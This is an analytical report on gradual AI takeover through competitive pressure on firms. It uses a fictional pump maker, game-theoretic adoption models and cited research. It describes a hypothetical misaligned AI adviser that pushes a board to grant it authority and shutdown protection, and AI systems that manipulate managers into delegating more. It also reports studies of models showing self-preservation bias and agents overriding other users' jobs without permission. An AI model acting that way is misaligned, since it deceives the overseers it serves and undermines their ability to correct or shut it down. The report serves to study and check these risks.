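# Competitive Pressure as a Route to AI Takeover: How Firms Could Be Persuaded to Let AI Run Them

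## The scenario and where it comes from

An AI takeover would occur if AI systems gained control over important decisions and people could not take it back. Novels and films usually show it as a revolt, and much of the research literature also imagines a fairly sudden seizure of power. A takeover could also happen more slowly, through the ordinary management of companies. A firm's leaders come to believe that rivals who let AI make their decisions will drive them out of business, so they let AI make theirs too. If enough firms do the same and cannot undo it, AI systems end up running a large part of the economy with the consent of the people who used to run it.

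Suppose a company makes pumps for water utilities. It employs 900 people, and for two years its managers have used an AI system to forecast orders and draft bids. In a quarterly briefing, the system tells the board that two of the firm's three main rivals now let AI set prices, choose suppliers and move staff between plants without a manager's approval. Those rivals answer a tender in four hours, while the pump maker takes nine days. The system projects that the firm will lose a third of its contracts within eighteen months, and it recommends that the board give it the same powers as the rivals' systems. The directors dislike the idea, but they are more worried about losing the contracts.

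The company is fictional. In this report, "the competition argument" is the reasoning in its briefing that a firm that does not let AI manage it will lose to rivals that do. "AI management" means that an AI system makes a firm's important decisions about money, staff and strategy, formally or in effect, whatever titles people keep.

### Five steps from advice to takeover

When the board reads that briefing, the pump maker is still a long way from losing control of anything. Five things have to happen, in this order:

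1. Someone, or some AI system, puts the competition argument to the firm's leaders.
2. The leaders believe it, or at least believe it enough that holding out looks like the bigger gamble.
3. They grant authority. The AI system may now set prices, sign purchase orders, and hire and dismiss people.
4. The firm comes to depend on the system. The staff who used to price bids by hand leave, and customers get used to an answer the same afternoon.
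5. The firm passes a point after which it cannot take the authority back, or can do so only at a cost it would not survive.

To grant authority is to delegate, which means giving another party the power to decide on one's behalf. In a company, shareholders delegate to directors and directors to a chief executive, and each can withdraw what they gave. Problems start when those with formal authority, the legal right to decide, lose effective control, meaning the ability to determine what happens. The pump maker's board could keep all its legal powers and still lose most of its effective control if the directors approve whatever the system proposes because nobody at the company can judge the proposals any more.

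*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AI that is smarter than people and acts on its own, describes how a chief executive might hand control to an AI. The executive's competitors use AI aides to make faster and better decisions, so the executive gets one too. It delivers results in ways the executive doesn't understand, and its advice keeps being good, until the executive only clicks "yes, go ahead". Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even a bylaw ordering the company to do what the fern wants would achieve little, since a fern cannot follow what a car company does. A board dealing with less capable AI, such as a good pricing system, can still ask for the figures, get a second opinion, or run one plant without the system for a month and see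 what happens.

In a passage titled "Erosion of Control," *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that dependence on AI would build up because rivals will outpace anyone who refuses to let it guide decisions. Once AI-managed operations set the pace of business, a firm needs still more AI just to keep up. The systems start with emails and paperwork, move on to running projects and departments, and end with supply chains that no person could manage. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to step back in, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. In this account, people give up control through a long series of small choices that each save time or money, without ever deciding to surrender it.

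The passage is about whole economies and armies, and that scale matters. If one pump maker loses control of its AI system, the worst result is probably that it goes bankrupt and the utilities buy their pumps elsewhere. A takeover needs many firms to lose control at roughly the same time, so that buyers have no unaffected supplier to switch to.

Definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the definition in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes a narrower definition from the 2026 edition of an international expert review, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is either extremely costly or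 impossible. For a company, regaining control would almost certainly become extremely costly before it became impossible. The pump maker, for example, could shut its AI down at any time, but it would lose a year's orders.

### Who makes the argument

An AI system wrote the pump maker's briefing, but the same words could come from several sources. What would have to be true for the story to end in a takeover depends a good deal on the source.

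Market pressure alone could lead to an AI takeover even if no person or AI system is aiming at one, the adviser works as its developers intended, and its projection is honest. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe how cost-benefit analysis would push institutions to rely on AI if it appears to decide more efficiently than people, and how AI could at some point replace the members of corporate boards. They add that this reliance could reinforce itself, because people may need AI auditors to check work that has become too difficult for them to check alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases like this, where people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Market pressure would be enough by itself only if AI managed firms better than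 people, or appeared to for long enough, if markets punished firms that held back, and if nothing else, such as a law or a pact among competitors, prevented it.

A misaligned AI could also use competitive pressure on purpose. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. Misalignment in this sense does not require malice. Suppose the developers of the pump maker's system wanted it to serve the firm's owners, but training left it with the aim of making the order book grow. Control over prices and hiring would help with that aim, as with nearly any other, and so would protection from being switched off. Such a system would make the competition argument to gain that control and protection.

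This version requires an AI with aims beyond its assigned task, enough skill to persuade a board, and overseers who fail to notice. The AI's argument doesn't have to be true, but if it is, the AI has no need to lie, and its briefing could be identical to an honest adviser's. Misalignment doesn't guarantee a takeover, because good enough safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control, as Uuk and colleagues point out.

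The same paper reviews experimental evidence on AI systems actively escaping human control. It covers 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including persuasion, strategic deception and self-preservation, and rates the case for this kind of loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating grades the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Most of the studies point towards danger, but they used artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating does not reflect current models. The review also excludes passive loss of control, so a board cannot use the rating to judge the risk from market pressure.

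People can also persuade firms to let AI run them, and they need only a motive and an audience. A software vendor has a sales target, a consultant earns more from a transformation than from a recommendation to wait, and an executive may want to cut the payroll or may simply be convinced. Their success can lead to an AI takeover only if the system is able to run the company. Otherwise, the board has just made a bad purchase. The vendor must also lose control of the system, because if it can still rewrite the software whenever it likes, the people at the vendor have control of the company.

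A few people have broader motives than earning a commission. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has written that humans will not remain the crown of creation and that this is all right, and the physicist Max Tegmark attributes a similar view to Google's co-founder Larry Page. These opinions concern the future of the cosmos and are far removed from decisions such as how a pump maker sets its prices, but they show that someone could argue for handing over control while fully understanding where it leads.

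Real cases would probably be mixtures. Aguirre expects people to grant some of the control while AI systems take the rest.

### Where the idea comes from

The market half of the scenario came first, in the blogger Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*. It describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program. Each step increases profits. Alexander didn't expect this to happen. He thought superintelligent AI would more likely emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch credited him with the phrase "ascended economy" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post in which management software spreads from industry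 to industry because firms without it fall behind.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, begins his argument with firms. At first people check an AI system's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, the checks start to look like waste, so managers drop them. They also give vaguer instructions. A system that has produced good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year is now told only to plan the next campaign. It needs more resources and authority to carry out open-ended orders, so the firm gives it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. If AI is highly skilled at all this, competitors overtake the companies that resist handing over control.

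The other half of Hendrycks's argument concerns which AI systems spread. Natural selection can operate outside biology, he argues, wherever variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants multiply faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions once companies copy and adapt whichever ones perform best. Useful systems will spread, but so will systems that only seem useful or are hard to remove. Hendrycks compares an agent ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will sometimes earn more, and a firm that looks only at earnings will copy it. He calls the resulting traits selfish, by which he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not it is intended.

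Once competition has made managers willing to give up control, Hendrycks writes, power-seeking AI systems will manipulate them into delegating more, and self-preserving ones will persuade them that an easily reached off-switch makes the system less reliable. The pump maker's directors would have a hard time spotting this, because they have spent two years granting sensible requests for a little more access, and a manipulative request would look like another of these. Each grant also lets the system do more, and once AI systems help to build their successors, people have less say over what the successors are like.

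Hendrycks wrote the paper for a general audience and presents the story as hypothetical. The paper argues from evolutionary theory and examples from the history of software, and has no data on how companies delegate. The claim most open to doubt is that competition will select for bad traits. Unlike in natural selection, people choose which AI systems to copy, and they can reject the ones that cheat. A pump maker that audits its margins will get rid of a system that only appears to make money, and it could lose all its public utility customers over one illegal bid. So deception helps a system spread only where buyers cannot detect it. Hendrycks expects detection to get harder, because the systems will have more information than the people rating them and because people stop checking what has not failed lately. He accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could hold the process back.

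Later writers have mostly returned to the market half. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, also describes control slipping away without a coup.

### Two factual premises

The argument in the pump maker's briefing depends on two claims, that AI manages a company better than people do and that markets ruin firms that wait. The board has a reason to act now only if both are true. If AI manages better but markets are slow, the firm can wait two years while its rivals find the faults, then buy a tested system. If markets are quick but AI manages no better than people, the firm could fail along with the rivals it copies.

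The works that make the case treat both claims mainly as forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to eventually make better and faster decisions, and say that firms which keep strict human oversight would then likely be at a significant disadvantage, which might grow until they could no longer compete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The pump maker's directors only need to know whether a system on sale this year would run their own business better, and what "better" covers. The definition matters because one terrible decision can bankrupt a company that could survive many mediocre ones, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI could beat human decision-makers on average and still make some decisions far worse than a person would.

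The pump maker already has AI forecasts and AI-drafted bids, so its directors are choosing between people who decide with AI advice and an AI system that decides without them. Some of the nine days the firm takes to answer a tender may be spent getting signatures, and some on work that AI could speed up while a manager still signs. The directors should count only the time and money saved by giving up the signature as a reason to hand over control.

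## When handing management to AI is rational for one firm and bad for all

Whether the pump maker should give up the signature depends partly on what its rivals do. A small model, made for this report with invented numbers, shows how.

Imagine an industry of many similar firms. Each decides once whether to adopt AI management, and each expects some share *q* of its rivals to adopt. Three quantities matter:

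- *k* is the adopter's own expected loss from weaker control, for example from bad contracts that nobody at the firm catches.
- *g* is what an adopter gains when none of its rivals has adopted. The gain shrinks as more of them do.
- *L* is what a firm that holds back loses when all its rivals have adopted.

Set a firm's value at zero if nobody adopts. Then adopting yields −*k* + *g*(1 − *q*), and holding back yields −*Lq*. If *L* is greater than *g*, so that being left behind hurts more than being ahead helps, a little algebra shows that a firm does better to adopt when

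*q* > (*k* − *g*) / (*L* − *g*).

The right-hand side is the adoption threshold. A firm does better to adopt if it expects more than this share of its rivals to do so. If *g* is 5%, *L* is 25% and *k* is 15% of the firm's present value, the threshold is 10/20, or one half.

| Share of rivals adopting | Result of adopting | Result of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 0 |
| 25% | −11.25 | −6.25 |
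| 50% | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| 75% | −13.75 | −18.75 |
| 100% | −15 | −25 |

If every firm adopts AI management, each is 15 worse off than if none had. No firm can escape this by going back alone, because it would lose 25. Having no firm adopt is also stable, because the first firm to adopt would lose 10.

### Three regimes

Suppose weaker control costs a firm only 3. A firm that adopts alone gains 2, and a firm that adopts along with everyone else loses 3, which is better than the 25 it would lose by holding out. Each firm does better by adopting whatever its rivals do, so all adopt and all end up 3 worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off when all make it, and it arises in the model whenever *k* is less than *g*. In this case, the pump maker's directors would not need a briefing about their rivals to be persuaded, because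 adopting would be profitable even if no rival did it.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a dilemma of this kind in the replacement of workers. A firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving, but the dismissed worker then spends less, and the lost sales are spread over every firm in the market. Suppose there are ten firms, automating a job saves 30, and the worker's lost spending comes to 40. The firm bears 4 of that loss and comes out 26 ahead. When all ten firms automate a job, each saves 30 and loses 40, so owners lose along with workers. The firms in the model foresee this but automate anyway, because automating remains more profitable for each of them even if they promise to hold back. The paper is about jobs in general and doesn't deal with who makes a firm's decisions, so only its logic, not its numbers, applies to AI management.

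*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game theory, includes a two-player version of this problem. The strategy chief of an AI platform must choose whether to automate its clients' jobs at full speed or phase the automation in, while a rival platform makes the same choice. A platform does best if it alone automates at full speed and worst if it alone phases automation in. If both automate at full speed, they risk unrest and emergency bans.

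If weaker control costs more than *L*, say 30, no firm should adopt, even as the last holdout, because it would give up 30 to avoid losing 25. The competition argument could then persuade a board only if the figures were wrong, either understating what the firm risks by adopting or exaggerating what it would lose by holding out.

When *k* is between *g* and *L*, as in the table, the firms are in a coordination game, where each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose. A board that expects 40% of its rivals to adopt should hold back, and one that expects 60% should adopt, even if the technology and the firm are the same. Arguments have the most force in this case, because an adviser who wants the board to adopt only has to change its estimate of how many rivals intend to, which the board can't look up.

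Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, derive the same three regimes for law practices, design studios and accounting offices that already use AI. Each firm chooses between keeping a full human team alongside the AI and letting the AI replace much of the team. A full team lets the firm charge more, but its payroll is a fixed cost that the firm can cover only when demand is high. An automated firm instead pays an outside supplier for each use of the AI. Staff spend their wages locally, so each firm's payroll adds to demand for the other firms. In the middle regime, there are two stable outcomes: all firms keep their teams, or all automate. Every firm earns more when all keep their teams, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone in an automated market would lose money.

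If a board has no idea what its rivals are planning and treats every share of them adopting, from none to all, as equally likely, it expects half to adopt on average. It therefore adopts if the threshold is below one half. With *k* at 15 it is undecided, but if a better system brings *k* down to 13, the threshold falls to 0.4 and the board adopts. Banerjee and Wang also get a cutoff of one half from a more elaborate model, in which profitability fluctuates and firms can reorganise very often. So a modest technical improvement could tip an industry into AI management even while the outcome that all its firms prefer is still stable.

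Beliefs matter even more when firms decide at different times, because a firm that reorganises today has to live with whatever the others do next. Banerjee and Wang give a formula, applicable to the model here, for the range in which expectations alone determine the outcome. Suppose the threshold is one half, each firm reconsiders every two years on average, firms discount the future at 5% a year, and switching is free. Then the industry can move to full adoption or back to human management from any starting point between about 5% and 95% adoption. Within that range, it is more profitable for each firm to do what it expects the rest to do, so either expectation can fulfil itself. Switching costs narrow the range. Still, the directors would learn much less than it seems from a count of how many rivals have adopted so far (two out of three, in the pump maker's briefing).

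The two games also call for different remedies. In the dilemma, firms that agree to hold back will each be tempted to cheat, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a standing tax on automation removes the temptation. In the coordination game, no firm wants to be the only adopter, so a believable assurance that the others will hold back is enough. Critch's post on management software, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares such processes to a group walking to a restaurant. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person. Likewise, if every board hears at once that firms will hand management to AI, and each knows the others have heard it, the prediction can lead them to do so.

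### Losses and gains the firms leave out

People outside the industry can also lose, such as dismissed staff or a town that relies on a badly made pump. Suppose each adopter does them harm *h*. This harm appears in neither formula, so it doesn't affect any firm's decision, however large it is.

Much of the harm from an AI takeover would be of this kind. If a takeover becomes likely only after thousands of firms have handed over control, each firm's choice adds almost nothing to the danger. A director who seriously fears a takeover could vote for AI management and truthfully say that voting against it would have made no noticeable difference.

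The model also leaves out the main reason for wanting AI management, which is that it might make firms more productive. Suppose it saves each adopter *b* whatever its rivals do. The net cost of adopting is then *k* − *b*. With *k* at 15 and *b* at 12, the net cost is 3 and the firms again face a prisoner's dilemma. With *b* at 20, every firm adopts and ends up 5 better off. Competition then pushes firms towards something they should want anyway, and if it also forces them to pass on some of the savings, buyers gain too. Someone who thinks the handover is beneficial can accept the whole model and believe that *b* is large and *h* is small.

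Whether they are right is an empirical question, and *b* and *h* could well rise together. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues studied teams of AI agents with a common goal. The teams could accomplish more than single agents, but they could act badly even when each agent had gone through alignment training, for instance by completing unethical or illegal tasks. A firm that adopted such a team would keep the extra output, and other people might bear much of the harm.

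### Why an owner might want a manager with other aims

Weaker control can also benefit a firm, as economists showed in the 1980s with the theory of strategic delegation. Thomas Schelling had observed in 1960 that extortionists employ thugs because a thug will carry out a threat that the employer might shrink from. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) applied this idea to business. A monopolist would like to scare off a newcomer by threatening a price war, but the newcomer knows that once it has entered, the monopolist will make more money by sharing the market. If the owner instead puts prices in the hands of a manager known to enjoy price wars, the newcomer has reason to stay away, and the owner makes more money than one who sets prices by profit alone.

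Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when both sides can do this. Two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition. The price falls as their total output rises. To get round numbers, suppose the profit on each unit is 30 minus their total output.

If both owners run their own firms, each firm makes 10 units. The profit per unit is 10, so each earns 100. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, because a firm whose rival makes 10 units earns *x*(20 − *x*) from making *x* units, which is highest when *x* is 10.

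Now one owner hires a manager and pays a bonus for volume, so that the manager acts as if every unit earned 7.5 more than it does. The manager makes 15 units. The rival knows about the bonus and cuts its own output to 7.5, its best reply. The profit per unit is 7.5, so the delegating owner earns 112.5 and the rival 56.25. The bonus makes the higher output credible because it gives the manager a reason to produce 15 units. The owner could not have got this result by announcing a plan to make 15, because the rival would know that an owner who cares only about profit would rather make 11.25 against a rival making 7.5.

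The rival owner can hire such a manager too. When both do, the best bonus is 6 per unit, each firm makes 12 units, and each owner earns 72.

| Who delegates | Output of each firm | Profit per unit | Profit of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 and 100 |
| One | 15 and 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 |
| Both | 12 and 12 | 6 | 72 and 72 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Delegating earns an owner 112.5 instead of 100 if the other owner doesn't delegate, and 72 instead of 56.25 if the other does. (If the lone delegator has to stick to the bonus of 6, the middle row becomes 112 and 64, and delegating is still better either way.) Only the owners lose when both delegate, since buyers get 24 units instead of 20, at a lower price.

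In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners deliberately give their managers almost the same aim as the pump maker's misaligned AI, a bigger order book. So an AI that puts too much weight on sales could earn its owner more than a perfectly loyal one, and the owner would have no reason to correct it, even if the owner knew its aim.

However, Fershtman and Judd show that this result reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. An owner then wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival will raise its own prices in response. Both owners gain, and their customers pay higher prices. Sklivas (1987) independently reached the same two conclusions in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. Pump makers bidding for tenders probably compete more on price than on quantity, so two AI managers keeping bids high may be a greater danger there than a ruinous race.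 The advantage of a distorted manager also shrinks as the number of firms grows.

People don't always behave as the theory predicts. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, had 72 students in Berlin play owners and managers in a market like the one above. Owners could offer a plain profit contract or one with a sales bonus. In theory they should choose the bonus, but they did so only 16% to 27% of the time, depending on how the experimenters matched the firms. They were right not to, because managers who faced an aggressive rival didn't back down. The theory predicted that these managers would cut output to 16 units, but they made between 20 and 23 on average, apparently because they were unwilling to let the rival gain from its aggression. A 2016 experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues, cited by Potters and Yang (2019) in *Delegation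 with complements and substitutes*, fit the theory better. Owners could reward managers for beating the rival firm and often did, though with milder incentives than the model recommends. An AI manager without the students' reluctance to yield might back down more readily, which would make aggression more profitable.

Delegation helps an owner only if rivals can see the manager's incentives and believe they will last. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) models sellers who steer a pricing agent through written instructions and then leave it with a fixed policy. In practice, an owner can rewrite the instructions in a minute, and rivals can't read them. A firm that wanted the full strategic benefit would have to make its AI visibly hard to overrule, which is also what makes an AI takeover possible.

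Two of the theory's assumptions don't hold for AI. The owner in Fershtman and Judd's model chooses the manager's aims and knows exactly what they are, but developers can't yet instil or verify an AI's aims with that precision. The manager in the model decides only how much to produce or what price to charge, whereas AI management extends to money, staff and strategy. In the threshold model's terms, the theory explains where some of *g* and *L* might come from and sets *k* to zero.

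### AI agents that act for different people

The models so far assume that each decision-maker serves its own side competently. An experiment with current AI systems suggests another source of loss. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving a whole group of users with a team of agents, one for each user. In most runs, the agents in a team could exchange messages. The experiment used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba and 77 scenarios in four settings. Researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers shared a queue for getting changes into a product before a deadline, patients shared a clinic's full calendar, and friends or colleagues shared a group order or a booking. A single agent could handle each request, so any shortfall should reflect how the agents worked together.

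The teams did worse than the single agent in every setting. The table gives results for two Anthropic models. The budget and queue figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
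| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers' queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that couldn't send messages reached only 7% of the best result on those tasks and 2% on the computing budget.

The failures seem to come more from poor coordination than from conflict. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the bookings, the agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the important request, but in a third to a half of cases it acted before the message reached it. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models did stop or shrink other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, but those runs usually produced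 more value overall, so this aggression doesn't explain the groups' poor results. Agents can also get in each other's way when they work for the same person or firm. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone.

*Worse Together* is weak evidence about rival companies. It compares teams of agents with a single agent that decides for everybody, which in a market would be a cartel. It doesn't compare them with human representatives, who might have done even worse. Simple fixes also improved the teams a great deal. Three extra instructions raised Opus 5's clinic teams to 95%, well above the single agent. But each fix relied on somebody who could instruct all the agents or change the platform they shared, as a clinic can, and nobody has that authority over competing firms. If many AI-managed firms depend on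 the same port or power grid, failures like these would make *k* rise with *q*. They would also harm firms that hadn't handed management to AI but use the same infrastructure.

### Changing the assumptions

Real firms differ, and small differences between them can decide whether a whole industry ends up under AI management. Suppose ten firms have *g* at 5 and *L* at 25 as before, but weaker control costs them 4, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21 and 23. The firm with a cost of 4 adopts whatever the others do. One of the second firm's nine rivals has now adopted, a share of about 0.11, which is just over its threshold of 0.1, so it adopts too. That puts the third firm over its threshold of 0.2, and so on up to the last, which gives up 23 to avoid losing 25. If the third firm's cost is 12 instead of 9, only the first two firms adopt, because no other firm's threshold is low enough. The two industries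 are almost the same, and an observer who knew only the average cost could not tell which would end up under AI management.

Differences between firms matter less if they all consult the same AI model. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine identical agents had to divide themselves between shared resources and could complete at most eight jobs. Groups running one model, Sol, averaged 6 jobs. When each agent also saw a different number, the average rose to 7.25, and when all nine saw the same number, it fell to 5.12. Agents that reason alike and see the same information tend to crowd into the same choice. Boards that ask copies of one AI adviser the same question might also make the same choice, and an industry could then jump straight from no adoption to full adoption.

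The model also assumed that *L* is greater than *g*. If most of the gain instead goes to the few firms that adopt early, and latecomers lose little, each adoption makes the next one less attractive. With *g* at 25, *L* at 5 and *k* at 15, half the firms adopt and half don't, and both groups end up 2.5 worse off. A later section takes up the empirical questions of how large the penalty for refusing is and whether it grows as rivals adopt.

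Firms usually compete with the same rivals year after year, so they can respond to a rival's restraint with their own. Huck and colleagues cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which people cooperated about 22% of the time when their partners changed and 52% when they kept the same partner. That is encouraging for an industry with four firms, where each can see what the others are doing. Repeated competition probably helps less where a firm can let an AI system take over its decisions without telling anyone.

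Some customers may pay extra for human control. If they add 5 to the value of every firm that keeps human managers, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If they add a little over 10, no firm should adopt AI management, even when all its rivals have. But in Banerjee and Wang's model, clients pay more for work by human teams and the trap still exists, because a premium on each sale is worth little once the market has shrunk.

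The remaining assumption is that a decision can't be reversed. If a firm can reliably return from AI management, it stands to lose less by adopting. If *k* falls from 15 to 8, the threshold drops to 0.15, so firms will adopt more readily but suffer less when it goes wrong. A firm that waits also benefits from being able to change its mind. If a late adopter can buy a tested system and catch up, so that it loses at most 12 by holding out instead of 25, then with *k* still at 15, no firm should adopt. The pump maker's decision therefore depends heavily on whether a contract lost this year is lost for good or comes up for tender again in three years.

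## How an AI adviser could make the case, and what a firm could check

The pump maker's directors can't observe most of what their decision depends on. They learn how many rivals are adopting AI management, what laggards lose, what adopters gain and how risky a handover is mainly from the briefing, which was written by the system that would receive the new powers. Small errors matter a good deal if they all favor the same choice. In the threshold model's original example, a firm should adopt if it expects more than half its rivals to do so. If the adviser understates the cost of weaker control by a fifth, and overstates both the gain from going first and the loss from holding out by a fifth, the threshold drops to a quarter.

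The adviser can produce errors like these without lying, by choosing true figures that favour one side or by making an honest mistake.

### Four claims to check

**How many rivals are adopting.** The briefing reported that two of the firm's three main rivals had adopted AI management. That could be accurate but misleading if the briefing left out six smaller rivals that have adopted nothing. The directors can learn a fair amount from customers, who will often mention how quickly a rival answered and who signed the bid, and from job adverts, which show whether a rival still hires people to price tenders. But they can't see whether a rival's managers ever overrule their system or, more importantly, what the other firms plan to do next. Competition law also limits how freely rivals can compare plans.

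An adviser could easily get this number wrong without meaning to. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested language models that choose products for shoppers. Adding a popularity claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" to the listings cut the models' accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. An adviser with the same weakness might treat a software vendor's claim about how many customers it has as evidence that the whole industry is adopting such software.

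To check how much firms lose by adopting late, directors can call the utilities that chose a competitor and ask why. If most of the lost bids failed on price, a faster answer wouldn't have saved them. Directors can also look up when each contract comes up for renewal, which limits how quickly the business could disappear. But nobody can observe in advance what the firm would lose over the next eighteen months by refusing, and if it adopts, nobody will ever find out.

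The projected loss of a third of the firm's contracts extends a recent trend, and language models seem to give recent trends too much weight. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that models' forecasts of share returns extended recent movements, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. These results may not apply to order books, but the directors could ask the system to redo its projection from a different starting quarter and see how much it changes.

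The best way for a firm to check how much adopters gain is to run a trial in which the system decides alone at one plant while a manager still approves its decisions at another. A trial can't show whether the gain would last once every rival had a similar system.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether language models favour AI when they give advice. Each of 11 models gave five ranked recommendations on investments, courses of study, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, and in nearly all the lists for start-ups. That alone doesn't prove bias, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The same models also estimated salaries, which could be checked against American labour records. They overestimated pay by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title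 to one that mentioned AI raised the estimate by 10%, while the real difference within matched pairs was under 3%.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested something closer to the board's question. They showed eight models from 2024 ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, then asked each model to bet on the better predictor. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half the trials. The models still bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and about 70% of the time in two of them. In a January 2026 repeat, newer models were much better at picking the stronger predictor, and the remaining bias was borderline. However, when asked directly, the newer models were more likely than the old ones to rate an algorithm as more trustworthy.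 A board that wants an AI system's view on human managers should therefore give it both track records instead of asking which it trusts.

Advice on business strategy seems to lean the other way. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business dilemmas to ChatGPT, Claude and other models. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly recommended augmentation, meaning AI that helps staff, over automation. They would probably have told the pump maker to keep its managers. The researchers think the models were repeating management fashion, and compare a language model to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Fashions change, so the same habit could produce the opposite advice in a few years.

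To judge how risky the handover is, a firm can have lawyers read the liability clauses and rehearse switching the system off. It can also ask an insurer to quote a price for covering the system's decisions, since the insurer will lose money if it misjudges the risk. These checks reveal little about rare disasters or how the system would behave with powers it has never held.

The adviser's conflict of interest is also sharpest here. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation could replace its current AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, with identical performance figures. In more than 40% of scenarios, 13 of the 23 models argued for keeping the current system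 when they were in its role and for replacing it when they were in the replacement's. As the current system, they invented switching costs and operational risks. As the replacement, they dismissed those costs and called a marginal improvement a "critical competitive advantage", which is more or less the competition argument.

The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. They were highest when the two systems performed almost equally, and generally lower for models that reasoned at length before answering. The prompt told each model which system it was, so a model with a high rate may have been arguing for its assigned side rather than trying to survive. Either way, a system that recommends itself to a board is an unreliable source on the cost of adopting it.

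### When the argument is true

Even if the directors check all four claims and find them true, they can't tell from this why the adviser recommends the handover. An honest adviser would recommend it because it is good for the firm, but a misaligned one would recommend it to gain the powers, and true claims would help it because they survive checking.

Checking whether a handover would be good for the firm can prevent a bad decision, but it reveals little about the adviser's aims. As an invented example, suppose the board thinks there is a 10% chance that its adviser is misaligned, and that a handover would be good for half of all firms. An honest adviser recommends it only to that half, while a misaligned one recommends it to every firm. When the directors hear the recommendation, they should raise their estimate from 10% to about 18%, because misaligned advisers make it more often. If they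 then confirm that a handover would be good for their firm, the estimate returns to 10%, because either kind of adviser would have recommended it.

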